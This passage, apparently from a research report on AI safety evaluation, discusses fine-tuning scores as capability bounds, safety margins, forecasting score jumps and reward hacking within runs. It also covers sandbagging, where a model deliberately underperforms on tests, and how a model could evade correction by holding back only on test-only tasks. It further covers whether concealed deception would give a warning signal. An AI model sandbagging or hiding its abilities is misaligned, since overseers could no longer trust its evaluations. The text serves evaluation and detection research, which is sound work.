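A fine-tuned model's score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because it shows only what one training procedure achieved. Developers often treat it as an upper bound on what anyone could get out of the model. It can work as an upper bound for a particular group of people if their data, computing power and methods are no better than the testers'. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve. Once anyone can download the weights, the estimate has to cover future methods too.

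A model trained to imitate human solutions may also do worse than one that finds its own, especially where the model's strengths differ from a person's. Reinforcement learning can find better strategies, but only if the model sometimes succeeds, so a skill with a near-zero success rate may need worked examples first.

Another problem is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Supervised fine-tuning should usually remove this, because holding back makes the right answers less likely and so raises the training loss. But this works only if the model also holds back on the training examples, so training may never correct a model that sandbags on just a few important tasks that appear only in the test. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid the strategies that would succeed, leaving nothing to reward.

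Even with a cooperative model and good examples, test results don't bound how well the model could perform with more data than the largest dataset tested, unless the developer has some reason to think the curve is smooth. One such reason is evidence that fine-tuning is eliciting a skill the model already has. If a few examples bring out most of the skill and further data adds little, a hidden threshold is less likely than if the model has learned nothing.

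### Setting a safety margin

A developer could add a safety margin by testing with more fine-tuning data than an attacker could plausibly collect. If an attacker could collect 1,000 good examples, the developer might test with 4,000 or 8,000. There is no theory of how large this margin should be, but the developer could estimate it on similar harmless tasks. If success on those tasks usually goes from undetectable to common within two doublings of the dataset, testing with only twice the attacker's data would be too little.

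For future models, developers have to set the safety margin in terms of computing power. On two of their benchmarks, Snell and colleagues could forecast a jump only up to about a doubling of training compute ahead, so a developer who used their method would need to repeat the forecast before its training compute had doubled. Planning around the early end of the forecast would also be safer. For APPS, that is 225 billion parameters, the lower end of the wider interval, rather than the central estimate of 325 billion.

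Within a single run, the time between tests has to be shorter than the warning time. A lead of 975 steps is of little use if the developer tests the model every 1,000 steps. SimHack's forecasts include the step that 80% of runs should pass before hacking takes over. Stopping there is more cautious than stopping at the median, though one run in five would already be hacking by then.

Several seeds are necessary because a run near a threshold can fail by chance. At the 40% success rate that Ootani saw at one dataset size, three runs would all fail to learn the skill 22% of the time, and six would all fail about 5% of the time. The single-sample failures in the emergence forecasts are a reason to vary the choice of training examples as well as the seed.

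Testing at closely spaced dataset sizes shows where the rise begins and how steep it is. In the pilot example, a team that tested only 200 and 2,000 examples would see the score go from zero to 94%. It would know that the model could learn the skill from 2,000 examples, but not whether 300 would be enough. That matters because many more attackers may be able to get 300 examples than 2,000. The developer can save money by starting with widely spaced sizes and filling in the gaps only where the score changes.

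### Whether deception would give a warning

Before many of the score jumps that researchers have analyzed, something inside the model had been changing gradually. If dangerous skills develop in the same way, a developer who tracks the right quantity should get some warning.

For deception, nobody knows what quantity to measure. A developer can measure how likely a model is to give the right answer to an arithmetic question, but there is no equivalent piece of text whose likelihood would track how well a model hides its abilities. A developer could measure how readily a model writes a deceptive plan when asked, but that may have little to do with whether it would deceive anyone unprompted. A model good at hiding its abilities might also keep such a measure low.

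One suggestion is to look for trends that reverse. If an alarming behaviour becomes steadily more likely as models get larger, then suddenly less likely in the next model, that model may have started to conceal the behaviour. But ordinary abilities often change irregularly with scale too, and better safety training would produce the same reversal.

Developers could also deliberately train models to deceive and check which internal signals change before the behaviour appears. They would need matching models that can't learn to deceive, to measure false alarms. Even then, a signal that works on these models could fail on a model that learned to deceive by some other route, just as an alarm with a perfect record in one language was wrong in every blocked run in Howe's trap language.
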